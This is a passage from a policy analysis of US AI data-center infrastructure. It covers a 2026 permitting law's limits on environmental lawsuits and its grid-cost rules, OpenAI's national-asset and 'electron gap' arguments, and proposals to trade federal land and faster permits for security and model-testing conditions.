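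Joule Post calls the new 150-day deadline for lawsuits the sharpest change in the law. Bookbinder, a lawyer who fiercely opposed the bill, was much less worried about it. He wrote that plaintiffs already try to sue quickly, and that 150 days is plenty for a group that has followed the review. Plaintiffs also have less to prepare, because they now go straight to the federal appeals court for the project's region, where a one-page petition is enough to start a case. Law360's *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push* reports that lawyers doubted that going straight to the appeals court would by itself bring faster results.

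The new rule on remedies matters more. Before the act, a judge who found a serious flaw in a review could void the approval that depended on it, and construction might have to stop. Now the court can only send the review back to the agency for correction (a remand), and the approval stays in force in the meantime. A judge also can't issue a preliminary injunction to halt work early on the basis of a NEPA violation alone. Bookbinder (2026) confirms in *The Managers' Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* that the November substitute kept the remand rule, and argues that agencies will put as little effort as possible into reviews that cannot endanger a project.

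The law also limits who can sue. For projects whose public comment period falls after December 3, 2026, plaintiffs must have raised the issue themselves during that period. Previously they could sue over an issue that anyone had raised. They must also show "direct harm", a term that Bookbinder says the bill left undefined and that judges could read narrowly.

Courts had already moved in this direction. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies substantial deference on the scope and quality of their reviews. Bookbinder acknowledges that judges had become reluctant to void permits over poor reviews, since the agency usually reaches the same decision again. The act therefore requires what judges were increasingly doing anyway, and removes the remaining risk that one of them will void a permit over a poor review. This matters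 more to lenders than the average outcome suggests, because they have to plan for the bad case.

Joule Post cites two studies of how long lawsuits delay energy projects. Resources for the Future found that solar and wind projects challenged in court took 53 months to reach operation, compared with 38 for the others. This difference probably overstates the effect of suing, because people are more likely to challenge projects that were already difficult. The Breakthrough Institute reviewed 387 appeals court cases and found that agencies won 71 percent of the challenges to energy projects, but that litigation delayed those projects by 3.9 years on average. Neither study concerns data centers, many of which never need a NEPA review.

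The act also shortens and narrows the reviews. Under the September version, agencies could combine several categorical exclusions for one project and accept an equivalent state or tribal review in place of their own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026). Agencies have until June 1, 2027, to rewrite their procedures. The Corps' nationwide permits, including the one that covers data centers, will last ten years instead of five.

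### Permits that outlast a president

Democrats had their own reason to make a deal. The Trump administration had obstructed wind and solar projects, including some that already held permits, and renewable energy companies wanted protection. Section 1401 bars federal agencies from revoking or changing permits they have already issued, for any type of project, except in limited circumstances.

One exception in the November substitute allows changes to prevent harm to health or the environment, but only if the harm is "immediate, specific, urgent, substantial, and proximate". Earthjustice argues that this would exclude a project that slowly raises cancer risks. Another exception covers actions taken under "any applicable law or regulation", which might be broad enough to defeat the rule's purpose. Earthjustice, which calls the resulting permits "forever permits", expects judges to disagree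 about this exception.

Two further sections put pressure on agencies. Section 1402 lets developers sue if the government treats their type of project unfairly, but they must show bad faith and a drop in permits compared with the previous ten years. Earthjustice reads Section 1403 as setting a one-year deadline for decisions on projects that need no detailed NEPA review.

Section 1401 probably does not protect data centers from future rules on compute, although Bookbinder believes the act shields any project with a federal permit from later changes in federal law. A duty to report training runs, for example, would apply to the company doing the training and would not change the building's wetlands permit. The exception for other laws also supports this narrower reading, and Congress can always override the act with a new statute. But an official who tried to limit compute by tightening a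 data center's existing permits would face a much harder legal fight than before.

### One gas-powered data center, before and after

Suppose a company wants to build a 500-megawatt data center with its own gas plant on private farmland. Construction would fill 12 acres of wetland, which is too much for a nationwide permit, so the company needs an individual permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. The state handles the air permit, so the Corps permit is the only federal approval the project needs. That permit triggers a review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA).

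Under the old procedure, the Corps spends a year on its review and issues the permit on March 1, 2024. Eighteen months later, with the walls up, a group of neighbors sues in a federal district court, arguing that the Corps ignored the risk of flooding downstream. They can make this argument even though they never mentioned flooding during the comment period, because a local farmer did. A year later the judge agrees. The judge may leave the permit in place while the Corps redoes its review, or may void it and stop the work in the wetland for another year or more. The company's lenders knew from the start that this could happen and charged more because of it.

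If the Corps instead issued the permit for the same project on March 1, 2028, the neighbors would have until July 29 to sue in the appeals court, and only if they had raised the flooding issue themselves. If they won a year later, the Corps would have to study the flooding properly, but the company would keep building and could start its turbines before the new study was finished. A president who took office in January 2029 and disliked gas plants could not simply withdraw the permit.

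The neighbors could still claim that the permit violated the Clean Water Act itself, and a judge may still order a halt on those grounds, though Bookbinder says the plaintiffs must meet a stricter test to get an early halt. The state's air permit, the county's zoning and the wait for turbines would not change. If the company redesigned the site to avoid the wetland, it might need no NEPA review under either procedure, in which case the new limits on NEPA lawsuits would save it no time.

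The act therefore helps data centers most through the pipelines and long transmission lines they connect to. These often cross federal land, rivers and several states, so they need federal approval much more often than a building does. Blum calls the act "very much a data center bill", even though most of the text concerns other things, because power is the biggest obstacle to opening new sites.

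### Who pays for the grid

The promise to protect ratepayers began as a voluntary pledge in March 2026. In September a House-passed bill on data centers' energy costs reached the Senate, where Heinrich blocked it because he thought it didn't go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*. The permitting act gave him a chance to get stronger protections for ratepayers.

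The law directs federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need, Edwards reports. The main change, according to *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026), is that utilities must charge data centers more for transmission service and use the extra money to reduce what other customers pay. States can add protections through an optional "Ratepayer Protection Floor".

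Suppose a region's transmission system costs $1 billion a year and data centers use a tenth of it. Under the usual method, data centers pay about $100 million and other customers pay the remaining $900 million, even if most of the newest lines were built for data centers. If regulators decide that the data centers' true share is $150 million, the other customers' bill falls to $850 million.

Supporters often said the act would collect $55 billion from data centers over a decade. The figure comes from Goggin and colleagues at the power consultancy Grid Strategies, who had support from the philanthropy Arnold Ventures. Data centers would have paid about $20 billion of it under existing policy, so the act accounts for the other $35 billion or so, about $3.5 billion a year. Even if all of that went to households and none to businesses, it would come to about $27 a year for each of the country's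 roughly 130 million households. The estimate predates the November substitute and depends on how many data centers companies build and how FERC writes the rules.

Another model suggests larger savings. In *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA*, King, Bower and colleagues (2026) at the research firm Rhodium Group projected that the September version would lower the average household's annual electricity bill by $50 to $78 in 2040. That estimate includes both the payments from data centers and the benefit of cheaper power plants reaching the grid. But two academics, Cha and Kircher (2026), told congressional staff in *BAAJA Data Center Provisions Have Few Affordability Benefits* that the legislation would speed up data center development while doing little or nothing to lower people's electricity bills.

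Some of this disagreement arises because a transmission charge covers the wires, not the price of electricity. According to ABC News, Energy Secretary Wright told reporters that the act guarantees that new data centers will bring their own power and that local prices will not increase. Regulators will find it much harder to keep the promise about prices than to enforce the rule on upgrades.

### A gift to data centers or a bill to make them pay

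Both sides in Congress wanted to be seen as tough on data centers. Whitehouse, one of the sponsors, called the act a "bipartisan whack against an industry run amok". Allie Rosenbluth of the environmental group Oil Change International called it "a massive giveaway to the data center industry". Opponents had planned to make this criticism within hours of the bill's release, according to a leaked transcript described in Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026). Some supporters replied that the act would not help data centers at all. Heatmap News rejects both this claim and the claim that the act is a massive giveaway.

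The act raises the price of using the grid and lowers the legal risk of expanding it, which is a good trade for large companies that care more about speed than power prices. It also creates a program to give local governments technical advice on data centers. This could help a town bargain or help a developer get approval, depending on who gives the advice.

On AI safety, the table of contents of the U.S. Senate's substitute lists nothing about what the computers are used for, apart from a section on collecting data about data centers' electricity use. The "make them pay" reading is about electricity bills, so a data center can satisfy it while training any model its owner likes.

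The act divided people who usually agree about climate change. The American Clean Power Association and Advanced Energy United, which represent clean energy companies, supported it because wind and solar farms need new lines to carry their power to cities. The climate group Evergreen Action also defended it, in *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026). The Sierra Club, the National Wildlife Federation, the League of Conservation Voters and Earthjustice opposed the act because it limited courts, helped gas pipelines and reduced the role of Native American tribes in historic preservation. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat who favors permitting reform, voted against it over tribal rights.

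St. John (2026) reports in *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill* that even groups that opposed the bill called its transmission reforms vital. King and colleagues expected the September version to add between 17 and 249 gigawatts of clean power by 2040 and to reduce greenhouse gas emissions in every case they modeled, while also increasing natural gas exports. That range is wide enough to support almost any opinion of the deal. Bookbinder took the middle case, in which the power sector's emissions in 2040 are about 3 percent lower than without the act, and concluded that the reduction wasn't worth the damage to environmental law.

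The clean energy companies were also relying on an administration that had been blocking their projects. The act gives them permits that are harder to revoke and a right to sue over unfair treatment, but the same officials will write the new procedures. In *Trump signs landmark energy permitting bill into law*, Geman (2026) expects new lobbying over those procedures, including how agencies review renewable projects and what data centers pay for the grid. Whitehouse and other Democrats have promised to watch closely.

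## The case for treating compute as a national asset

AI companies are among the richest businesses in the world, so supporters of the buildout have to explain why government should help them at all. Most give some version of the national-asset argument:

1. AI will largely decide which countries are economically and militarily strong.
2. The country with the most compute will lead in AI.
3. Electricity and permits now limit how much compute the US can have.
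4. China is adding electricity faster.
5. The US government should therefore remove obstacles to the buildout and add no new ones.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* describes a race for "global dominance" in AI. In Brunswick Review, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, agreed with Vladimir Putin that whoever wins this contest "wins the world". The case for treating compute as a national asset holds even if AI only does for armies and factories what ordinary computers did, because a country would still rather not depend on a rival for AI.

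OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), the company's fullest statement of the argument, adds a moral reason. OpenAI argues that countries that export AI infrastructure will set the standards for everyone who buys it, and it wants those countries to be democracies. It warns that China is already selling surveillance systems to poorer countries, which may find it hard to switch later.

Leadership in AI also depends on data and talent, which OpenAI itself lists alongside chips and energy. But the argument depends only on more compute helping, other things being equal, and research on scaling supports that. Government can also speed up the construction of a power line much more easily than it can improve a company's algorithms. According to the White House, the US already leads in data-center construction, computing hardware and models, while its energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s.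 On this view, the US could lose its lead for lack of electricity.

In an October letter to the White House science office, Lehane (2025) gave examples of the delays: critical equipment often took more than two years to arrive, and Cardinal-Hickory Creek, a Midwestern transmission line, took 13 years to complete. If a developer has to wait three years for power, its rivals get that much more time to train models.

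### 429 gigawatts against 51

The letter mainly compares new power capacity in 2024, when China added 429 gigawatts and the United States added 51. Lehane called the difference an "electron gap" and asked the government to aim for 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year, about twice the US figure for 2024. China's addition equaled about a third of the whole US grid's 1,251 gigawatts. OpenAI wrote in its public summary, *Seizing the AI opportunity* (2025), that "electrons are the new oil".

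These figures are rated capacity, the most that a plant can produce at one moment. The energy it delivers depends on how much of the time it runs:

average output = rated capacity × capacity factor.

A nuclear plant with a capacity factor of 90 percent averages 0.9 gigawatts for each gigawatt of capacity, while a solar farm at 25 percent averages 0.25 gigawatts and produces nothing at night. Most of the 429 gigawatts of capacity China added in 2024 was solar and wind, so its average output is far lower. But most of the US additions were solar panels and batteries, and batteries only store what other plants produce. Adjusting for actual output therefore lowers both countries' figures and may not change the ratio much. OpenAI's comparison of nuclear reactors avoids this problem. As of September 2025, China had 33 under construction and the US had none.

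The letter's figure for the US share of electricity growth is confusing. Lehane wrote that China accounted for more than half of global electricity growth and that the US contributed "51 GW, or 12%". The 12 percent can't be the US share of the world's new capacity, because the world total would then be 425 gigawatts, less than China added alone. *Electrons Are Destiny* gives 12 percent as the US share of global growth in electricity, a figure OpenAI takes from the International Energy Agency. By coincidence, 51 gigawatts is also about 12 percent of the 429 gigawatts China added.

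The comparison also leaves out what the electricity is for. China's new plants supply steel mills, factories and more than a billion people as well as data centers. The American target of 100 gigawatts a year also covers ordinary growth in demand and replacements for old plants, and Lehane didn't say how much of it AI needs. OpenAI's plans at the time came to nearly 7 gigawatts over three years. Running those sites constantly would take about 8 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, or 28 of solar plus storage, which is between 3 and 9 percent of the 300 gigawatts the target would add in that time. AI's full share would be several times larger because other companies are building too, but a country could miss the target by a wide margin and still supply its data centers.

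A national total also doesn't show where electricity is available. A data center in Virginia gains nothing from a solar farm in Nevada unless there are lines to carry the power, and the fight at FERC over large loads was mostly about grid connections and who pays for them. The gap with China is real, but it's weaker evidence about AI than about industry in general.

Meeting the target would also create conflict within the coalition. Latitude Media expects renewables would inevitably supply most of the 100 gigawatts, along with some gas, because solar and batteries can be installed quickly while gas turbines are heavily backordered. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) promises to build AI infrastructure while rejecting "radical climate dogma", and the administration spent the following year obstructing wind and solar projects.

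### The trillion-dollar claim

Lehane also wrote that the first $1 trillion invested in AI infrastructure could add more than 5 percent to GDP growth over three years. The figure comes from an internal OpenAI analysis, and the letter includes only the result. US GDP is about $30 trillion a year, so 5 percent is about $1.5 trillion. If that is the total extra output over the three years, each dollar invested would yield $1.50 of output, which is optimistic but possible. If the economy would instead be permanently 5 percent larger, the same investment would add about $1.5 trillion of output every year, which is very hard to believe.

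Much of the money would go to chips, and East Asia makes the vast majority of the most advanced ones, according to OpenAI's own paper. Imported chips don't count toward US GDP. Data centers may also take resources from other industries. Axios' *OpenAI sees chance to reindustrialize U.S* cites Bloomberg figures showing that spending on factory construction had fallen 2.5 percent in 2025, while spending on data centers had risen almost 18 percent. An analysis OpenAI commissioned found that the company's plans alone would require about 20 percent of the existing workforce in skilled trades over five years. OpenAI presents this as a source of jobs, but unless the country trains many more electricians, some of those workers will come from other construction.

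### Faster permits and fewer AI laws

Some supporters of this argument want only help with construction. In its account of the Action Plan, the American Public Power Association pointed its members to the infrastructure section, including new exclusions from environmental review. OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* asked for faster permits, loan guarantees for buying US-made chips, and priority access to turbines and transformers under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct scarce goods to essential uses. It did not ask for changes to AI laws.

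Lehane wanted the government to "step back" from regulating construction and "lean in" with money. In his October letter, he also proposed tax credits for data centers and a national reserve of copper, aluminum and other materials.

The letter also contains a separate request about AI itself. Lehane wanted Congress to give "liability protections such as preemption of state laws and regulations" on frontier safety to companies that work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models. His wording treats preemption as a form of liability protection, but the two have different effects. Preemption removes a state's rule, while liability protection can leave the rule in place but limit what a company owes when someone is harmed.

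The administration objected to regulation more broadly. The White House promised in its Action Plan to dismantle "unnecessary regulatory barriers" to AI development, and quoted Vice President Vance's warning that onerous rules could paralyze the technology. The super PAC Leading the Future campaigns against state AI rules and pledged $5 million in Florida's race for governor, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026).

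The premises about China and electricity directly support faster permits, but they support preemption only if state AI laws slow developers down enough to matter. A law that makes a company publish its safety tests doesn't delay the construction of a substation. Lehane complained that a patchwork of state laws on national security would slow companies down. That is a fair worry if fifty states have conflicting rules, but it supports having a single set of rules, which could be strict.

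The argument is much stronger against licensing than against a reporting duty. Suppose US developers are six months ahead of China's, and each new model must wait three months for a license before training starts. If Chinese developers face no such wait and nothing else changes, the lead is gone after two models. A cap could end it sooner. A reporting duty causes almost no delay, so the argument gives little reason to oppose it. Governments also tend to track resources they consider strategic, so if electrons really are the new oil, officials have good reason to want to know who is using them and for what.

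### OpenAI and licensing, from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI once wanted much more regulation than this. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* for a hearing in May 2023, Altman (2023) suggested "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capability. At the hearing, he proposed a new agency that could issue licenses and take them away, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. He preferred to set the threshold by what a model can do, but accepted that lawmakers could use computing power instead (The Washington Times, 2023).

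Six days later Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wanted an international authority to inspect and restrict projects above a threshold of capability or "resources like compute", and thought tracking compute and energy use would help make this workable. They also raised the possibility of limiting how fast frontier AI could improve each year.

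Axios (2025) reported that by March 2025 the leading companies had gone from asking for regulation to asking for policies that would help them grow and beat China. Lehane's October letter fits that description. Then in June 2026 OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) called for a legal requirement that CAISI test the most capable models before release. Under the proposal, Congress would override state laws on the same risks only once this federal system existed, and companies would get no blanket protection from liability.

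CAISI's job under this plan would be "not to approve or block deployments". If it missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway, so the rule's strength would depend on the agency's staffing, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out. Some supporters liked that the agency would have no veto. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, quotes Dean Ball, who helped draft the Action Plan, praising civilian testing as the way to ensure that it "does not become a licensing regime".

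In September OpenAI went further, asking Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned and calling for shared standards on when development should slow or stop (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Lehane describes an alignment test before deployment as something OpenAI had imposed on its own Astra model, though The Next Web lists a compulsory test among the requests. On November 30 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with proof of adequate safeguards required before anyone passes each limit. They did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

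So OpenAI has returned to the idea that some models should have to wait. But in 2023 Altman wanted a government agency with the power to refuse, and none of these 2026 proposals names one.

OpenAI was still making the national-asset argument in June 2026. Its blueprint from that month calls leadership in compute "a frontier safety strategy" because, it says, leadership would let the US evaluate and govern the most powerful systems. This version of the argument allows for new rules. The administration has also shifted. By October 2026 it was setting up its first system for policing developers of superintelligence, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*.

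### Whether self-interest discredits the argument

OpenAI would profit from nearly everything it has asked for. Loan guarantees would make its chips cheaper to finance, and faster permits would let it open data centers sooner. The Next Web argues that even OpenAI's calls for regulation may help it against smaller rivals, because large laboratories already do most of what it wants the law to require. Lehane responds that the rules should cover only a handful of well-funded laboratories, but this leaves open how they would affect a company trying to become one.

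OpenAI's self-interest doesn't make its argument wrong, but it is a reason to check the evidence. The 429-gigawatt figure draws on US government statistics that anyone can look up. Outsiders can't check the claim about GDP growth in the same way, so it deserves much less weight. Self-interest probably biases the argument most through the choice of comparisons. OpenAI compares the two countries' new power plants, where the US is far behind, and says much less about computing hardware, where the White House says the US leads.

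People with no financial stake in data centers have also accepted most of the premises. Biden's infrastructure order, for example, relied on similar reasoning but attached conditions. Someone can believe that AI matters enormously, that it needs power and that China is building faster, and still think the government should ask for something in return.

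## The case for building with conditions

Government controls public land, permits, much of the access to the grid, and cheap finance, all of which data-center builders need and can't easily replace. Some people who want more US compute propose giving builders these things sooner in return for protecting their models from theft, disclosing more about them, or letting officials test them.

A president can offer this trade under existing land and leasing laws, whereas a licensing system would probably need an act of Congress. The trade is gentler than licensing because a company that dislikes the terms can build somewhere else, but that is also its main weakness.

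Supporters add that a data center on US soil is subject to US law. American courts can enforce a contract with its owner, and the FBI can investigate a theft. Washington would need another government's help to do the same for a site in Abu Dhabi. But US jurisdiction only matters if there is a rule to enforce. After the 2023 order was repealed, no general federal rule required developers to report their training runs or test their models, so the conditions would have to include one.

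### Biden's terms for federal land

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. It directed the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three sites each where companies could build data centers capable of training frontier models. The order set a goal of issuing all the construction permits by the end of 2025. To shorten later reviews, agencies would study the environmental effects of data centers in general before anyone chose a site. They would also work with grid operators to connect the sites by the end of 2027.

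The lease terms are in the Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). A company leasing the land had to accept these:

- **Power:** It had to secure enough new clean power for the site's planned needs and match its use hour by hour, so surplus solar power at noon could not offset gas burned at midnight. A gas plant counted as clean only if it captured at least 90 percent of its carbon dioxide and stored it permanently.
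- **Costs:** It had to pay a market rent, the agencies' costs for environmental reviews, any transmission lines the site needed and the eventual dismantling.
- **Security:** It had to follow federal standards for physical, cyber and supply-chain security. These covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run elsewhere.
- **Model evaluation:** It had to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. The memorandum would "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" of the models at the site, to assess national-security and other significant risks.
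- **Investors:** It had to report who was financing the site and the models, and limit the role of anyone the Defense or Energy secretary objected to on national-security grounds.
- **Access:** It had to offer the government its models for national-security work at market rates or better, and plan to rent spare computing power to startups.
- **Chips:** If it both developed AI and ran the site, it had to buy some advanced chips made in the United States or plan how to start using them.

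Labor standards were less strict. When choosing the winners, the departments favored applicants for paying prevailing wages, hiring registered apprentices and signing a project labor agreement, but the order didn't list these among the lease terms.

The evaluation duty was also mild. The order didn't specify which tests the institute would run or what would happen if a model did badly, and it gave the institute no power to stop a training run. But the duty covered models that a company only ran or stored at the site, as well as those it trained there. Applicants also had to describe the frontier training they planned, so officials would have learned about some projects before construction began.

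The departments had to impose these terms only as far as their legal powers, national defense and the public interest allowed, which gave a reluctant secretary wide discretion to leave any of them out.

### Repeal before the first lease

Trump left Biden's infrastructure order in force for his first six months in office. Under its schedule, the departments should have asked companies for proposals by March 31, 2025, and announced the winners by June 30.

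The Department of Energy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025), published on April 7, listed 16 possible sites. The department kept Biden's targets of starting construction by the end of 2025 and operating by the end of 2027, and suggested that leases could make companies bear the costs. But it cited an order by Trump rather than Biden's and said it was not yet inviting bids. The law firm Perkins Coie found the request "largely consistent" with Biden's order, while the trade news site Utility Dive noted that the request didn't specify clean energy. The department asked companies about cybersecurity but not about testing their models.

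No company appears to have signed a lease on Biden's terms before Trump revoked them on July 23, in his order on data-center permits. Biden's order is a good example of what a bargain might contain, but nobody knows whether builders would have accepted its terms.

Trump's order, also in the Federal Register, kept the offer of land and dropped most of what Biden had wanted for it:

| Subject | Biden's order, January 2025 | Trump's order, July 2025 |
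|---|---|---|
| Land | Energy and Defense sites for data centers, Interior land for clean power | Energy, Interior and Defense sites |
| Power | New clean power, matched hourly | No clean-power rule; supports gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment |
| Costs | The company pays | No general rule; offers loans, grants and tax incentives |
| Security | Federal standards, including for model weights | No standards for models; military leases must consider base security |
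| Model evaluation | Memorandum with the AI Safety Institute | None |
| Labor | Counts when choosing winners | None |
| Investors | Reporting and limits | None |

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) dismissed Biden's terms as "pages of DEI and climate requirements". The clean-power rule was a climate requirement, but the security standards, investor checks and model evaluations were not DEI or climate requirements. Trump could have kept them while removing the rest.

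Some of Biden's terms later returned. The government still wants builders to bring new power and pay for it, but the power no longer has to be clean. In July 2026 the Energy Department chose the investment firm Brookfield to build a 1.8-gigawatt data center campus at a former government uranium enrichment site in Paducah, Kentucky. The energy company NextEra plans to supply it with 2 gigawatts of gas power and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), private investors will provide the more than $100 billion needed, and the plant will be large enough to send surplus power to the grid, in line with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. The announced commitments cover electricity, jobs and investment, but not the AI models.

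Paducah was on the 2025 list of 16 sites, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). Savannah River in South Carolina was also on the list. The engineering contractor Amentum is negotiating a lease there for a data center with 2 gigawatts of its own generation, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). Biden's plan to put AI data centers on federal land has largely survived, but without his terms for AI safety.

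### Anthropic's two requests

Anthropic asked for faster construction in the same month that Trump revoked Biden's order. Its *Build AI in America* (2025) estimated that the US AI sector would need at least 50 gigawatts of capacity by 2028, and that a single training run might use a 5-gigawatt data center by then.

Anthropic wanted the government to lease Defense and Energy Department land to data center builders so they could avoid state and local zoning, which often blocks energy projects. Builders would need a NEPA review instead, which the federal government can speed up. Connecting to the grid took four to six years, and Anthropic wanted to cut that to two or three. As a last resort, it suggested using the Defense Production Act to make utilities connect the most important sites. It opposed limiting which power sources developers could use, which put it closer to Trump than to Biden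 on clean power.

That July, Anthropic separately proposed requiring the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and the results of their safety tests. In September it endorsed SB 53, a California bill with similar requirements, which became law later that month. The company evidently saw no conflict between building very large data centers and disclosing more about the models trained in them.

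But Anthropic did not propose trading one for the other. Its infrastructure paper attaches no testing or transparency duty to the land and permits it requests. Keeping them separate makes sense because a transparency law covers every large developer wherever it builds, while a lease binds only the tenant. Anthropic's support is also a smaller concession than it looks, since the company already published much of what it wanted the law to require. Its example is good evidence that the two policies are compatible, but much weaker evidence that builders would accept new duties in exchange for land.

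### Special compute zones

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposed an explicit trade in early 2025. Its *Special Compute Zones* calls for regions where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts each. The government would shorten environmental reviews, help finance new kinds of power plant and use the Defense Production Act to move orders for turbines and transformers to the front of the queue. In return, companies would have to defend their data centers against the most capable foreign hackers.

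IFP bases its case for conditions on a market failure. The whole country would suffer if China stole a powerful model, but the developer would bear only part of the loss. A developer that spends time and money on better security may also fall behind rivals that don't. The government could offset that disadvantage by giving more secure companies earlier access to power.

The conditions would require companies to follow existing federal standards, including the strictest cybersecurity level for defense contractors and the rules for cloud services that hold highly sensitive unclassified data. IFP considers these standards inadequate alone, so it also wants intelligence agencies to test the sites' security by attacking them, help screen staff and protect chip shipments. In *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, a shorter version of the proposal on rebuilding.tech, IFP's Tim Fist adds that building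 frontier models domestically would let the US withhold their abilities from adversaries. IFP (2025) also formally submitted the idea to the federal government.

IFP thought Biden's order had the right idea but lacked a full plan for speeding up permits and dealing with scarce equipment. It also thought the order's security terms were too weak, and objected that its clean-power rule excluded the ordinary gas plants IFP expected companies to need in the near term. Trump's July order partly addressed the complaints about permits, equipment and gas plants, but moved further from the security terms IFP wanted.

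These conditions would do more to prevent theft of a model than to stop a developer from training a dangerous one. A company could guard its model perfectly and still release it with serious faults. Biden's evaluation memorandum addressed that problem, though only mildly.

Other groups want different things from builders. The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the industry, argues that data centers on federal land should have to meet renewable-energy mandates and take part in studies of their cost to local ratepayers. Each of these aims is reasonable, but builders will accept only a limited burden, so a government that uses its bargaining power to get clean electricity has less left to get model testing.

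### What a year's earlier start is worth

A company will accept conditions only if they cost less than the public offer is worth. Suppose it can open a one-gigawatt data center on federal land a year sooner than on private land, under these assumptions:

- The site costs $50 billion, a little less per gigawatt than Paducah, and the owner spreads this evenly over five years. That comes to $10 billion a year.
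- Electricity, staff and other running costs come to $1 billion a year. At IFP's price of 9 cents per kilowatt-hour and 80 percent use, electricity accounts for about $630 million of this.
- The owner rents out the computing power for $13 billion a year.
- Opening early adds a year of business and doesn't merely move it forward. Interest and taxes are left out.

The extra year is then worth

$13 billion − $10 billion − $1 billion = $2 billion.

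Suppose the government asks for clean power, better security and model testing. At 80 percent use, the site consumes about 7 million megawatt-hours a year. If clean power costs $40 more per megawatt-hour, the company pays an extra $280 million a year, or $1.4 billion over five years. If security adds 2 percent to the cost of the site and helping with tests costs $50 million a year, the company pays another $1 billion for security and $250 million for testing over five years.

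Together, the conditions cost the company $2.65 billion, so it builds on private land and the government gets nothing. Without the clean-power rule, the remaining conditions cost $1.25 billion, and the company accepts them.

These costs are illustrative, and the result changes easily. If the federal site saves six months instead of twelve, the offer is worth $1 billion and the company will accept testing but not security. If rents rise to $15 billion a year, the offer is worth $4 billion and the company will accept all three conditions. If rents fall to $11 billion, an early start is worth nothing. Testing is the most robust condition, because it would have to cost eight times as much to use up, by itself, the $2 billion that the original offer is worth.

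A frontier developer might pay far more than an ordinary landlord, because a year's delay could end its lead over competitors. IFP estimates that electricity is only about 5 percent of the cost of owning an AI data center, which helps explain why Microsoft agreed to pay above the market price for power from Three Mile Island. The worst condition the government could set for such a company is one that takes a long time to meet.

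It is unclear whether using federal land saves a year. Biden wanted sites running at full capacity by the end of 2027, but the Energy Department expects construction at Paducah to finish in 2031. Parts of that campus may open sooner. Bidders also risk the government changing its mind. The department praised two sites at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in October 2025 and asked for proposals, then declined to accept them (Pounds, *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, August 2026).

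Builders also have alternatives. Stargate's first site, for example, is on private land in Texas. IFP worried most about the Gulf states, which offer cheap fossil fuels and large sovereign wealth funds. US export controls on chips make it harder to build there, but when the Trump administration abandoned the country quotas on compute, it made foreign sites more attractive and weakened its own bargaining position at home.

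As more towns and states refuse data centers, federal sites beyond the reach of local zoning become more valuable, and the government could ask for more in return. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026) describes overcoming local opposition as one of the administration's aims in offering federal land.

The federal government also has much less to offer on permits in exchange for safety duties than it had in January 2025, because Trump's July 2025 order and the 2026 permitting act both eased permitting without setting any requirements for data centers' models. It can still offer land, loans and help with connections.

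### Whether the conditions would last

Even if a company accepts the conditions, officials may not enforce them. Once the company has spent $50 billion on a site, officials are unlikely to close it over a failed security audit, because local jobs, tax revenue and perhaps some of the military's AI systems will depend on it. A company that expects this can agree to almost any conditions at the start and ask officials to relax them later.

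Biden's order supports this objection only partly. His conditions disappeared within about six months, before anyone had started building under them. That is evidence that a new president can easily drop a policy, but it doesn't show what happens to a signed agreement.

Supporters of conditions can reply that the terms belong in the lease, because revoking an executive order does not by itself cancel a signed contract. The penalties should be small enough that the government would be willing to impose them. IFP points to the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories. It lets the Commerce Department require regular security reports and take money back from companies that break the terms. Biden's order also called for regulations, with penalties, to protect computing hardware on military sites.

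Land can work the same way if the government releases it in stages. Amentum is negotiating a phased lease at Savannah River. If a 2-gigawatt project had four equal phases, a company that failed an audit could lose the next 500 megawatts until it fixed the problem, while its existing buildings kept running. Officials could more plausibly carry out that threat than a threat to shut the whole site.

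Lease conditions address the worry about companies better than the worry about governments. A government can waive the terms of its own leases, and an administration that doesn't want to test models will not punish a tenant for avoiding tests. Congress could make the conditions harder to abandon by writing them into law. And because the 2026 permitting act protects permits that agencies have already issued, officials who want a safety condition in a permit now have to include it from the start.

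## The case for slowing or capping the buildout

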